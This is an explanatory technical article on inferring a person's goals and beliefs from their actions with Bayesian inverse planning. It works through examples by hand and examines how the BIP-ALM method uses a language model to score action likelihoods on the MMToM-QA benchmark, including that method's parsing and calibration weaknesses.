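# Inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions with language models: likelihood scoring and the limits of prompting

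## Why actions are evidence about goals and beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent and to use them to explain or predict its behaviour. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Suppose Emily comes into her kitchen, walks past a wine glass and opens the microwave. Someone watching would guess that she does not want the glass, since she could have taken it already. They would also guess that she probably wants something else, perhaps food, and thinks it may be in the microwave. The observer cannot see Emily's goal or belief, but infers both by asking what would make a fairly sensible person act this way. Over the past two decades, cognitive scientists have developed ways to calculate such inferences.

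*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a scene much like this one in a set of questions about a person searching a home. In its version, the microwave holds a cupcake, and the reader must say whether the person, Emily, has been trying to get the cupcake or a wine glass. Her goal is what she is trying to bring about, here getting one of those objects. Her belief is what she takes to be true of the world, such as which containers might hold a cupcake, and it may be wrong.

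A well-known test from developmental psychology checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne test its name in 1985, building on an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. The test needs a false belief because an observer who ignores beliefs and assumes that everyone knows the facts will still predict behaviour correctly when everyone does know them.

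Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. Anne's belief that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket is second-order, because it is about what someone else believes. One can be correct while the other is wrong. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief is correct, but Anne wrongly thinks Sally still believes the marble is in the basket.

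### The agent as a planner

To treat an action as evidence, an observer needs some rule that links mental states to actions. The usual choice is to picture the agent as a planner with partial information. It cannot see everything, so it keeps track of what might be where, and it picks actions that it expects to reach its goal without much wasted effort. The formal version is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there). In Emily's kitchen its main parts look like this:

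- State: how things really are. Emily is by the table, the glass is on it, and the cupcake is in the closed microwave.
- Action: something Emily can do that may change the state, such as walking to the microwave or opening it.
- Observation: the part of the state that reaches her. In the simulated homes of Jin and colleagues, a person sees every object in the same room except those inside closed containers.
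- Belief: a probability for each way the world might be. Emily might give 60% to the cupcake being in the microwave and 40% to the fridge.
- Goal: what earns a reward. Getting the cupcake pays off, and every step on the way costs a little.
- Policy: the probabilities with which she chooses each action, given her goal and her belief.

The true contents of the microwave affect Emily's choice only through what she has seen. If her flatmate ate the cupcake this morning without her knowing, she will still open the microwave.

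A perfectly rational agent would always take the best action. That is too strict for an observer, since one small detour would then rule out every hypothesis under which the detour was not optimal. Most work in this area therefore uses a softer rule, the Boltzmann-rational policy, also known as softmax. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, give it in its standard form:

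P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the reward the agent can expect, minus costs, if it takes that action and acts sensibly afterwards. The probability that the agent takes an action is exp(β × value) for that action, divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it takes the best action nearly every time. Only differences in value affect the probabilities. If one of two actions is better by one unit, the agent is e^β times as likely to choose it, which is about 1.6 times at β = 0.5 and about 12 times at β = 2.5.

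A known weakness of the Boltzmann rule is that it treats mistakes as separate random slips from a fully worked-out plan, whereas people often fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a maze that deliberately uses its only key on the nearest door and then can no longer reach the gem it wanted. The paper models such an agent as one that searches a limited distance ahead, acts on the partial plan, and then plans again. The Boltzmann rule is probably good enough for short searches of a kitchen, but it will misread someone who makes one bad plan and follows it faithfully.

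### Bayes' rule, worked by hand

The policy runs from mental states to actions. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer saw anything. P(action | goal) is the action likelihood, which the policy gives directly. The observer multiplies the two for each goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all the goals. The rescaled values are the posterior.

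Emily is at the table. She wants either the cupcake or the wine glass, and she can either pick up the glass or walk on. The values below are invented, and each step subtracts one unit. If she wants the glass, picking it up now has value −1, and walking on and coming back for it has value −3. If she wants the cupcake, walking on has value −4, and stopping to pick up the glass first has value −5.

In this example, β = 1. If Emily wants the glass, walking on is worse by two units, so its probability is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If she wants the cupcake, walking on is better by one unit, so its probability is e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. With a prior of one half for each goal, the posterior for the cupcake is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio, 0.73/0.12 or about 6, multiplies the prior odds of 1 to give posterior odds of about 6 to 1 for the cupcake.

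How far one action should move the observer depends heavily on β:

| β | P(walks on), if she wants the cupcake | P(walks on), if she wants the glass | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for the cupcake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 49 | 0.98 |

The posterior also depends on the prior. If the observer had initially given the cupcake a probability of only 0.1, its posterior probability at β = 1 would be about 0.41, and the wine glass would still be the better guess.

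Then Emily opens the microwave. Suppose this has probability 0.5 if she wants the cupcake and 0.1 if she wants the glass. The likelihood ratio for this action is 5, so the odds that she wants the cupcake rise from about 6 to about 31, and the posterior probability rises from 0.86 to 0.97. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that her goal doesn't change.

To infer what Emily thinks is in the microwave, the observer must score hypotheses, each of which pairs a candidate goal with a candidate belief. Emily is likely to open the microwave if she wants the cupcake and thinks it may be inside, but unlikely to if she wants the cupcake and is sure it is elsewhere. The observer learns only which hypothesis on the list best explains her action. "She wants a plate and thinks there is one in the microwave" would explain it equally well, but that hypothesis gets no probability if nobody put it on the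 list.

Some actions are no evidence either way. In an animation by Chandra and colleagues, a robot wants to help a piece of cheese reach a coloured tile, but the cheese is already there, so the robot does nothing. An indifferent robot would also do nothing, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their Bayesian observer rightly stays unsure. Their paper is mainly about choosing movements that push an observer towards a particular conclusion, such as that the robot is helpful, or that it seems helpful and then turns out to be hostile. The calculation is therefore only safe when the agent isn't choosing its actions to influence what an observer concludes.

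### Bayesian inverse planning

Bayesian inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have led a roughly rational agent to act as observed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum named the approach in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) and tested it against human judgement. In their first experiment, 16 people watched an animation of an agent moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused at various points, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

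What an action is evidence for depends on what else the agent could have done. The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the agent walked round the wall, viewers became less inclined to think it was heading for the goal just behind the gap, because an agent with that goal would have gone straight through. When the wall was solid, the same path did not count against that goal.

A version of the model that allowed the agent to change its goal now and then correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. However, a simple rule that used only the agent's last move reached 0.96, so modeling the agent's planning improved the fit very little on most paths. It helped in the mazes with a gap, where the last few steps were ambiguous and the earlier route was informative. The advantage was much larger in a third experiment, in which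 viewers had to predict an agent's future path from its habit of passing through some intermediate point. A planning model with subgoals correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extension of the simple rule.

The fixed-goal model fit best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2.0, because the fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise. Anyone who gets a very low β from such a model should suspect the list of goals before concluding that the agent is erratic.

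All of this assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so its beliefs were true. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption and modelled the agent as a POMDP planner. In its main example, a hungry student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that the student most wanted Mexican food, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene, and had gone round the building mistakenly expecting to find one there.

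Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version of the model where the agent always knew the truth, the correlation was 0.72 for desires but about zero for beliefs. A rule based on motion alone, with ten weights fitted to the data from this one experiment, again did surprisingly well. It matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but fell well short of it on desires (0.62).

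These impressive fits to people's judgments about cartoon agents show that human observers reason roughly as though they were inverting a planner. They are only indirect evidence that the method recovers the true goals of real people, who may behave less consistently than the animated agents.

### The cost of planning for every hypothesis

To compute the action likelihood, an observer needs the value of each action under each hypothesis, which means solving the agent's planning problem for every goal and belief under consideration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this deeply intractable outside the simplest domains, even when the observer infers only goals. Adding beliefs makes it harder. Baker and colleagues left beliefs out in 2009 partly because optimal planning in a POMDP is intractable, and the 2017 work relied on approximate solvers and very small worlds. Its second experiment, in which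 viewers inferred the locations of three food carts from a customer's search, had 24 possible worlds.

The furnished apartments used by Jin and colleagues contain on average about 16 containers and surfaces and 26 objects. If any object could be in any place, that would allow 16^26 arrangements, or roughly 2 × 10^31. By comparison, Baker and colleagues noted in 2017 that good solvers could handle millions of states. Jin and colleagues shrink the problem a great deal by tracking each object's location separately, but they still identify the policy as the computational bottleneck. It is needed for every hypothesis at every step, the belief changes as the person opens doors, and the average video in their collection shows 36 actions.

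There are two ways to reduce the computation spent on planning. One is to keep the planner but have it do less, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do by extending partial plans only when new actions arrive. The other is to get the action probabilities from a method that does not plan explicitly.

A language model is a candidate for estimating how likely an action is because it already assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose that after some prompt the model gives "open" a probability of 0.4, and then gives "microwave" 0.25. The phrase "open microwave" has probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. In practice,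 people add logarithms to avoid multiplying many tiny numbers. Here the log-probability of the phrase is ln 0.4 + ln 0.25 = ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30.

If a prompt describes Emily's kitchen, her goal of getting a cupcake, and the places where she thinks one might be, the probability that a language model assigns to "open microwave" as the continuation can serve as an estimate of her policy. To score a rival hypothesis, one changes the goal or the belief in the prompt and runs the model again, without searching through possible plans. Jin and colleagues use this idea in their method, BIP-ALM. It is plausible because models learn from a great deal of text about people looking for things in sensible places. It is also risky, because although the softmax has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with logits in place of β times the value, ordinary training on text does not make the logits track an action's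 value to Emily.

### Reasoning forwards and reasoning backwards

An observer can infer what someone believes by reasoning forwards from what they saw. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally saw the marble go into the basket but didn't see it being moved, so she thinks it is still there. This inference requires only an accurate record of who saw what, not a policy. An observer can also reason backwards from what someone did to what they want and believe, as with Emily and the microwave. This requires a policy and a set of hypotheses, and it usually shows only how likely each hypothesis is.

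Baker and colleagues note that people combine forward and backward reasoning. In the food truck example, the observer reasons forwards to conclude that the student learns about the Lebanese truck on rounding the corner, and backwards from the whole walk to conclude that the student had hoped to find the Mexican one. But tests of language models have often covered only forward reasoning. According to Jin and colleagues, the commonly used text benchmarks contain no questions about goals, so a high score on them does not show whether a model can explain why somebody opened a door.

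A backward answer usually relies on forward reasoning at every step, though a forward answer can be right without any theory of how people choose their actions. Emily's walk past the table is evidence against the wine glass being her goal only if she saw it there. If she was looking for a wine glass but a cereal box hid this one from her, she would still walk on, and an observer who missed the box would confidently rule out the right goal.

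## Writing down the scene, the agent's belief and the competing hypotheses

Before a language model can score Emily's decision to open the microwave, someone has to write down what is in the kitchen, where she may think the cupcake is, and the competing explanations of her behaviour. Jin and colleagues describe this preparation in detail for BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), so their procedure is a good example. The procedure produces a symbolic state, which describes the scene in simple statements called predicates, such as In(apple, fridge).

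### Text into predicates and commands

Each question in the collection comes with a written inventory of the apartment and an account of what the person did. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, splits the text into the state of the apartment, the actions and the question, then rewrites each part by following a few worked examples in the prompt. "The oven contains a salmon" becomes "A salmon is in the oven", and then In(salmon, oven). A sentence saying that Jennifer goes to the kitchen and strides up to the oven becomes two commands, "walktowards kitchen" and "walktowards oven".

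This is easier than parsing most real text. Jin and colleagues generated the descriptions from the simulator's own records using templates, then had GPT-4 improve the wording. The parser is therefore mostly reversing a paraphrase by the same model, and the underlying inventory is complete and accurate, whereas a witness's account of a kitchen would probably contain omissions and errors.

The choice of notation also affects how often parsing succeeds. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on translating 125 English sentences about a game player's beliefs into formulas. With output restricted to well-formed formulas, 91% of the translations had the right meaning when the notation had its own terms for "believes", "might" and so on, compared with 42% when the model had to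 write the same content as bare probability comparisons. Without that restriction, the first figure fell to 69%.

### Video into a scene graph

The video adds details missing from the text, such as which objects the person walks past. For each frame, BIP-ALM combines the colour image with depth measurements to place every visible point in three dimensions, and then estimates a box around each object. From these boxes it builds a scene graph, a network whose nodes are the objects and the person. An edge between two nodes means that one is inside the other or that they are close together. Each container's node also records whether the container is open, which BIP-ALM infers from changes in the size of its box.

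All this requires knowing which pixels belong to which object and how the person's body is positioned. Jin and colleagues took both from the simulator, as ground-truth segmentation maps and human poses. This inflates every BIP-ALM result that uses video, because the system never misidentifies an object. It also favors BIP-ALM in comparisons with other models, since GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received eight ordinary frames per video. The text-only comparison doesn't have this problem.

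*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much error real vision would introduce. Its related system, LIMP, handles scenes with two people and uses a general vision model to recognise actions from the video. LIMP's action accuracy was 54.4% from video alone and 86.6% after a second model filled gaps from the text, for instance by inferring that "some object" was probably juice. The scenes are different, so one can't simply subtract these errors from BIP-ALM's score.

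The repair did not fix one kind of mistake. When a person only opened and closed a fridge, the vision model's output sometimes also included taking something out, and the text had no information that could correct this. This is a serious error for goal inference, because closing a fridge without taking anything suggests that the person wants nothing in it.

### Merging the two sources

BIP-ALM combines the predicates from the text and video to form the initial state. It then matches the actions in the text with those in the video and divides the video into one segment per action, with each segment serving as a time step. At each step, it updates the previous state with what the new frame shows, producing a sequence of states and a sequence of actions.

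If the text and video conflict, BIP-ALM keeps the predicate from the text and discards the one from the video. Jin and colleagues say they do this because vision is noisy, and add that in other settings the sources could be weighed by reliability. The rule is safe on their data because the text is derived from the simulator's records. If the text came from a careless witness and the video from a good camera, it would be better to keep the predicate from the video.

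BIP-ALM also can't fill in facts that are missing from the video. Shi and colleagues point out that real situations rarely come with a full list of the objects present, so LIMP reconstructs the initial state from people's actions and speech. If Alice takes a carrot from the fridge, the carrot must have been there. This method is sensible, but it recovers only the objects that people handle or mention. It might miss the best evidence about Emily's goal, the wine glass she walks past without touching.

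### The question as two hypotheses

GPT-4 next classifies the question as being about a belief or a goal, and extracts the objects and containers named in the question. This produces two hypotheses, each with a goal object and a statement about where that object is.

In one example, Elizabeth has searched the oven and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the fridge. The question is whether, assuming she wants a bottle of wine, she thinks there is one in the fridge. Both hypotheses have wine as the goal. One adds the belief In(wine, fridge) and the other adds ¬In(wine, fridge), where ¬ means "not".

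When the question is about goals, the competing hypotheses have different goal objects, such as wine and an apple, and each includes a record of where the person might expect to find that object.

### The belief list and its update

BIP-ALM tracks the person's beliefs in a separate record for each object. It assumes that the person initially considers every possible location equally likely, so with four containers, each has a probability of 1/4.

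Suppose Emily opens the fridge and sees no cupcake. The fridge's probability drops to 0, and Bayes' rule gives the other three containers 1/3 each, because she was certain to find no cupcake in the fridge if the cupcake was in any of those three. If she then looks in the cabinet and finds nothing, the other two have 1/2 each. The remaining places are always equally likely, so a list of them is enough to record her belief. If she sees the cupcake, the list shrinks to the place where she saw it.

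Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use the same representation and state the rule as "unobserved locations are removed", which could mislead someone implementing it. The phrase must mean places where the person looked and did not see the object, because removing the places where she hasn't looked would leave her nowhere to search.

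In the following invented example, Emily wants the only cupcake in the apartment, and all four containers are closed when she comes in.

| Step | What happens | Where the cupcake is | Emily's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Emily enters the kitchen | Oven | Microwave, fridge, oven, cabinet |
| 1 | She opens the fridge and closes it | Oven | Microwave, oven, cabinet |
| 2 | She opens the cabinet and closes it | Oven | Microwave, oven |
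| 3 | She leaves to take a phone call, and her flatmate moves the cupcake to the fridge | Fridge | Microwave, oven |

After step 2 Emily is uncertain but not wrong, because the true location is still on her list. After step 3 she has a false belief, because the state changed without her seeing it and her list stayed the same. When she comes back, an observer should expect her to try the microwave or the oven.

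A separate program works out which predicates the person can see at each step and edits the list by rule, without using the language model that scores actions. The finished list then goes into the scoring prompt, along with the state and the goal. Jin and colleagues trained their models the same way, giving them the belief as part of the input and teaching them to predict only the action. So when BIP-ALM gets a false-belief question right, it is ordinary code that has tracked what the person has seen. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model could estimate the belief update too, but that would risk bringing back the tracking errors that the rule avoids.

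Step 3 could not happen in Jin and colleagues' own questions, which involve only one person. Nothing moves without her seeing it, so a correct update never deletes the true location. The hypotheses introduce the false beliefs. In one question, Jennifer is about to open a living-room cabinet, and the question supposes that she wants a cupcake. The cabinet contains none, but the correct answer is that she thinks it does. She is making a hopeful guess, whereas Sally in the Sally-Anne test relies on an outdated memory. Good results on these questions are therefore not evidence that the method works when objects move unseen, although the rule should handle such cases if the record of who saw what is right.

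### "She thinks it is not in the fridge"

To represent the hypothesis that Elizabeth thinks the fridge has none, BIP-ALM deletes the fridge from the list of places where she might still look for wine. If the list contained the fridge, the microwave and the living-room cabinet, the microwave and the cabinet remain. The symbolic state doesn't change, so the fridge may well contain wine.

For the opposite hypothesis, BIP-ALM uses a list that keeps the fridge and deletes one other place, such as the microwave. It makes one such list for each of the other places and estimates how likely Elizabeth's action is under each shortened list. If deleting the fridge makes her action less likely than deleting any other place does, the program infers that she thinks the wine could be in the fridge.

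"Could be" is weaker than the answer option, which says that Elizabeth thinks there *is* a bottle in the fridge. In one hypothesis she is certain the fridge holds no wine, while in the other she only thinks it might. This imbalance probably does little harm when the task is to pick the better of two options, but it would matter when reporting how strongly she believes something.

### What a list cannot express

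A list of possible places doesn't show how likely the agent thinks each one is. Ying and colleagues fitted probability thresholds to people's ratings of sentences about beliefs, and got 0.20 for "might", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". If the places on a list are equally likely, a single place has a probability of 1 and two places have 0.5 each. No list gives a place a probability between 0.5 and 1, so lists can't distinguish "believes" from "must". With six places, each has about 0.17, which is too low even for "might".

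This can make ordinary behaviour hard to explain. In one of Ying and colleagues' scenarios, a player looking for a key walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and then heads back to box 3 without trying box 1. The player probably thought box 3 was less likely than box 2 to hold the key, but more likely than box 1. A list that includes box 3 gives it the same standing as the other two, and a list that omits it leaves the return unexplained.

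Their own model stores a belief as a set of possible states with weights, and sets a state's weight to zero when the player sees something that rules it out. They divide the weight into three equal units to keep the calculation manageable. For a single key and four boxes, this gives 20 starting beliefs, compared with 15 non-empty lists, so a small scene requires only modest computation. However, three units can't give four boxes equal weight.

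Separate lists also omit connections between beliefs. Finding wine glasses in a cabinet might make Emily suspect that the wine is nearby, but BIP-ALM's list for wine would not change. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by modelling how beliefs influence one another over time, including in data on wildfire evacuations.

The written description also leaves out continuous space. In one question, William has checked the first kitchen cabinet and is walking towards the fifth. The right answer depends on recognizing that this path could also take him to the dishwasher, where there is a dish bowl. The command "walktowards 5th kitchencabinet" doesn't give his direction or what lies beyond the cabinet. Jin and colleagues list this case among BIP-ALM's failures.

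Finally, a list of possible cupcake locations can't represent what Emily thinks her flatmate wants. LIMP's hypotheses therefore include the agent's belief about the other person's goal, and whether the agent means to help, hinder or ignore that person. BIP-ALM scored 33.9%, about chance, on Shi and colleagues' three-option questions about pairs of people. Tracking what each of several characters believes about the others needs a larger structure, such as the belief graphs in SymbolicToM.

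### How one parsing error spreads

One worked example in the action-parsing prompt that Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 contains two mistakes. The original text places Mark in the bathroom, but the parsed version begins "In the bedroom" and leaves out his walk to the third kitchen cabinet. GPT-4 may not repeat such mistakes in its output, but they are realistic errors whose effects can be traced.

Suppose Mark wants a plate, and there is one in plain view on the bedroom coffee table. He starts in the bathroom and never sees it, so he goes to search the kitchen. But the parsed text wrongly places him in the bedroom at the start, so the update rule records that he saw the plate and narrows his list of possible plate locations to the coffee table. Every move he makes in the kitchen then counts as evidence against his real goal. If the wrong list halves the likelihood of each of his next five actions,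 the odds that he wants a plate fall by a factor of 32. The video would show him in the bathroom, but if the merging step treats his location like any other predicate, it will discard that evidence in favour of the text.

Other parsing errors also carry through to later steps. If the parser skips the dishwasher, no list will contain it. If it omits a walking action, later actions in the text may line up with the wrong parts of the video. A strict output grammar would not catch the wrong room, because "In the bedroom" is well formed. Printing the list after every step and checking it against the original text is worthwhile, because the final score does not show that Mark started in the wrong room.

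## Scoring the observed action with a language model

BIP-ALM uses the states, the actions and the belief lists to choose between two hypotheses. It extends the calculation from Emily's kitchen to many steps, and to beliefs as well as goals. The language model supplies the action likelihoods, and the remaining calculation is ordinary arithmetic.

### The posterior and the ratio

Let g stand for the goal and π for the policy, and let sₖ, bₖ and aₖ stand for the state, the person's belief and the person's action at step k. Jin and colleagues start from the joint posterior over the goal and the current belief, at step t:

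P(g, bₜ | states and actions up to t) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × ∏ₖ [π(aₖ | g, bₖ) × P(bₖ | bₖ₋₁, sₖ)]

P(g) and P(b₀) are the priors for the goal and the starting belief. For each step from 1 to t, the product includes the probability of the action given the goal and the current belief, and the probability of the current belief given the previous belief and what the person can now see.

The published formula has a small error. Its left side includes actions only up to t − 1, but the product on the right includes the action at t. In Jin and colleagues' first posted version, the action likelihoods stop at t − 1, so the two sides agree. The formula above includes the action at t on both sides because comparing hypotheses requires it.

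Strictly, the right side is the probability of a goal together with one complete history of beliefs. An exact calculation would add the probabilities of all histories that end in the same belief. BIP-ALM avoids this by estimating a single history from what the person could see.

Now take two hypotheses. H₁ pairs the goal g₁ with the current belief b₁, and H₂ pairs g₂ with b₂. Dividing one posterior by the other gives

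P(H₁) / P(H₂) = [π(aₜ | g₁, b₁) / π(aₜ | g₂, b₂)] × [P(b₁ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ) / P(b₂ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)] × ∏ₖ [π(aₖ | g₁, b̂ₖ) / π(aₖ | g₂, b̂ₖ)]

Here the product stops at step t − 1, and b̂ₖ is the estimated belief at step k. The ratio has three factors:

- Latest action: how likely the action at step t is under each hypothesised goal and belief.
- Current belief: how probable each hypothesised belief is, given the estimated belief one step earlier and what the person can see now.
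- Earlier actions: how likely everything before step t is under each goal, using the estimated past beliefs.

Leaving out the goal priors is right only if the two goals were equally likely to begin with. Otherwise, the observer should multiply the ratio by the prior odds.

The factor for the current belief also contains a prior. Jin and colleagues' example ratios contain only action likelihoods, so in effect they treat the two hypothesised beliefs as equally probable beforehand. But if a water glass could be in any of five places, an observer might reasonably give "she thinks it is in the microwave" a prior of 1/5 and "she thinks it is somewhere else" a prior of 4/5. The observed action would then have to be more than four times as likely under the microwave hypothesis for that hypothesis to be the more probable one.

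In questions about beliefs, both hypotheses have the same goal and use the same estimated past beliefs, so the earlier actions have identical likelihoods and cancel. In one question, Charles wants a salmon. He has passed the fridge without opening it, searched two cabinets, and is now walking to the dishwasher. The question is whether he thinks there is a salmon in the fridge. It is meant to test the use of past behaviour, but only his latest move affects the answer in this formula. A fuller calculation would let each belief hypothesis cover the past too, so each time Charles ignored the fridge would add a little evidence that he has thought all along that it has no salmon.

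### Reading a probability from the prompt

To get an action likelihood, BIP-ALM gives the language model a prompt with four fields: goal, state, belief and action. The action field is empty. With invented contents, and a shortened state, a prompt looks like this:

```
goal: cupcake
state: Emily is in the kitchen, close to the microwave.
  The microwave is closed. A cupcake is in the microwave.
  A wineglass is on the kitchentable.
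belief (possible locations the person suspects the cupcake
  could be): microwave, 2nd kitchencabinet
action:
```

Emily's next action was "open microwave". A standard way to score it is to append "open microwave" to the prompt, run the model once over the whole text, and add up the log-probabilities of the action's tokens. The program does not have the model generate an action and check for a match, because that would reveal only the action the model rates most probable. The prompt for the rival hypothesis has "wineglass" as the goal and the list for that object in the belief field.

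A command's score can be too high when the command is also the beginning of another. If the tokenizer splits "kitchentable" into "kitchen" and "table", the score for "walktowards kitchen" also includes the probability of "walktowards kitchentable". Including the line break or full stop that ends the command in the score solves this.

The prompt omits earlier actions, which affect it only through the current state and the belief list, as a POMDP policy requires. This keeps the prompt short, but the belief list must then include everything relevant that the person has learned.

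The state field, on the other hand, may contain too much, because it includes the contents of closed containers, which Emily can't see. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the true next action is opening a microwave with a cupcake inside. With the video alone, BIP-ALM lacks the cupcake's location and predicts that Emily will go to a place such as a cabinet. With the text alone, it has the cupcake's location but not the fact that Emily is already standing at the microwave, so it predicts that she will walk there. With both, it correctly predicts that she will open the microwave. Jin and colleagues offer this as a reason to combine the sources, and it is one, but it also suggests that the hidden cupcake is affecting the prediction, when a correct policy would respond only to what Emily believes.

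Including the hidden contents in the scoring prompt will tend to push the answer towards true beliefs. A simple test is to swap the contents of a closed container, keep the belief list fixed, and score the action again. The likelihood shouldn't change. The program needs the true state to work out what Emily has seen, but once it has her belief list, it could leave the hidden contents out of the scoring prompt. A model trained on full states would probably need retraining first.

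### A three-step example

Suppose Emily wants either a cupcake (goal A) or an apple (goal B). She walks to the fridge, opens it, and closes it without taking anything, although an apple is in plain view inside. The likelihoods below are invented.

| Step | Action | Likelihood if cupcake | Likelihood if apple | Ratio | Posterior for cupcake so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks to the fridge | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
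| 2 | Opens the fridge | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Closes the fridge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.91 |

The products are 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.045 for the cupcake and 0.28 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0042 for the apple. Their ratio is about 10.7, so with equal priors the cupcake's posterior probability is 10.7/11.7, or about 0.91.

Nearly all of this comes from the 0.05. If the model had given 0.10 for closing the door on the apple, the posterior would be 0.84, and if it had given 0.01, 0.98. Small likelihoods therefore deserve the most attention, but they are also hard to estimate well, since training data contains few examples of people doing things that make no sense for their goal.

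Scoring a long search requires logarithms. If each of 36 actions has probability 0.01, their product is 10⁻⁷², which is too small for the common 32-bit number format. Zhang and colleagues write the comparison of hypotheses as a sum over steps for their own planner. In the example, the three log ratios of 0.07, −0.18 and 2.48 add up to 2.37, which is the natural logarithm of 10.7.

A sum over many steps can also accumulate errors. If a model's likelihoods favour one goal by 10% at every step, for reasons unrelated to the person, then after 36 actions the likelihood ratio is off by a factor of 1.1³⁶, or about 31. Printing each step's contribution helps because it shows whether the answer depends on one informative action or on dozens of slight preferences, which are harder to check.

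### Two ratios from BIP-ALM

Jin and colleagues report the likelihood ratios for two questions, computed with a fine-tuned LLaMA 2. In the first, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. The task is to decide whether she thinks there is a water glass inside, assuming she wants one. Under the model, she is 1.82 times as likely to open the microwave if she thinks there is a glass inside as if she does not. With equal priors, the posterior probability that she holds this false belief, which is the correct answer, is 1.82/2.82, or about 0.65.

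In the second, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it. The question is whether she wants a salmon or a plate. The ratio for salmon over plate is 1.32, so the posterior for salmon, the correct answer, is about 0.57.

The ratio of 1.32 covers both of Karen's actions. After she opens the oven, the ratio is 0.73, which favours the plate, so closing the oven contributes a factor of 1.32/0.73, or about 1.8. This is surprisingly weak evidence. It would be very odd for someone who wants a plate to see one in the oven and shut the door, so a factor of 10 or 20 would seem more sensible.

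The 0.73 is also questionable. Jin and colleagues explain that opening the oven is more likely under the plate hypothesis because there is a plate in the oven, but Karen had not yet looked inside. This seems to be the same problem with hidden contents, and here it reduces the correct hypothesis's lead.

In a forced choice between two options, any ratio above 1 in favour of the right answer counts as correct. Elizabeth's 1.82 and Karen's 1.32 each earn the same mark as a ratio of 500 would. That is a reasonable way to score a test, but accuracy doesn't show how confident an observer should be in one answer. If the posteriors were well calibrated, answers like the one about Karen would be wrong about 43% of the time, so a household robot deciding whether to fetch her a salmon would do better to ask her first.

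Conclusions drawn from ratios this close to 1 are also easily reversed. The natural logarithm of 1.32 is only 0.28, so a change in the prompt that shifted the difference in log-probabilities by 0.3 toward the other answer would reverse the conclusion about Karen.

### Testing whether she thinks it is not there

For questions like the one about Elizabeth, BIP-ALM uses the deletion test described earlier. It removes one place at a time from the list and checks which removal makes her action least likely. Every shortened list has the same number of places, which is probably an advantage over comparing the full list with one that lacks the microwave.

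The invented figures below cover two separate moments in a search. In both, the person has four places left on her list, and the question is whether she thinks the object is in the microwave.

| Place deleted from the list | Likelihood of "open microwave" | Likelihood of "walktowards fridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Fridge | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Dishwasher | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Cabinet | 0.20 | 0.29 |

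When she is about to open the microwave, deleting the microwave gives the lowest likelihood, so BIP-ALM answers that she thinks the object could be there. The likelihood ratio is 2.2 if one deletes the fridge for comparison and 1.8 if one deletes the cabinet. An implementer who wants a posterior as well as an answer has to decide how to combine the two ratios.

When she is walking to the fridge, deleting the fridge gives the lowest likelihood, so BIP-ALM's answer is that she does not think the object is in the microwave. But walking to the fridge doesn't show that she has ruled out the microwave. She may consider all four places equally likely and be trying the fridge first because it is closer.

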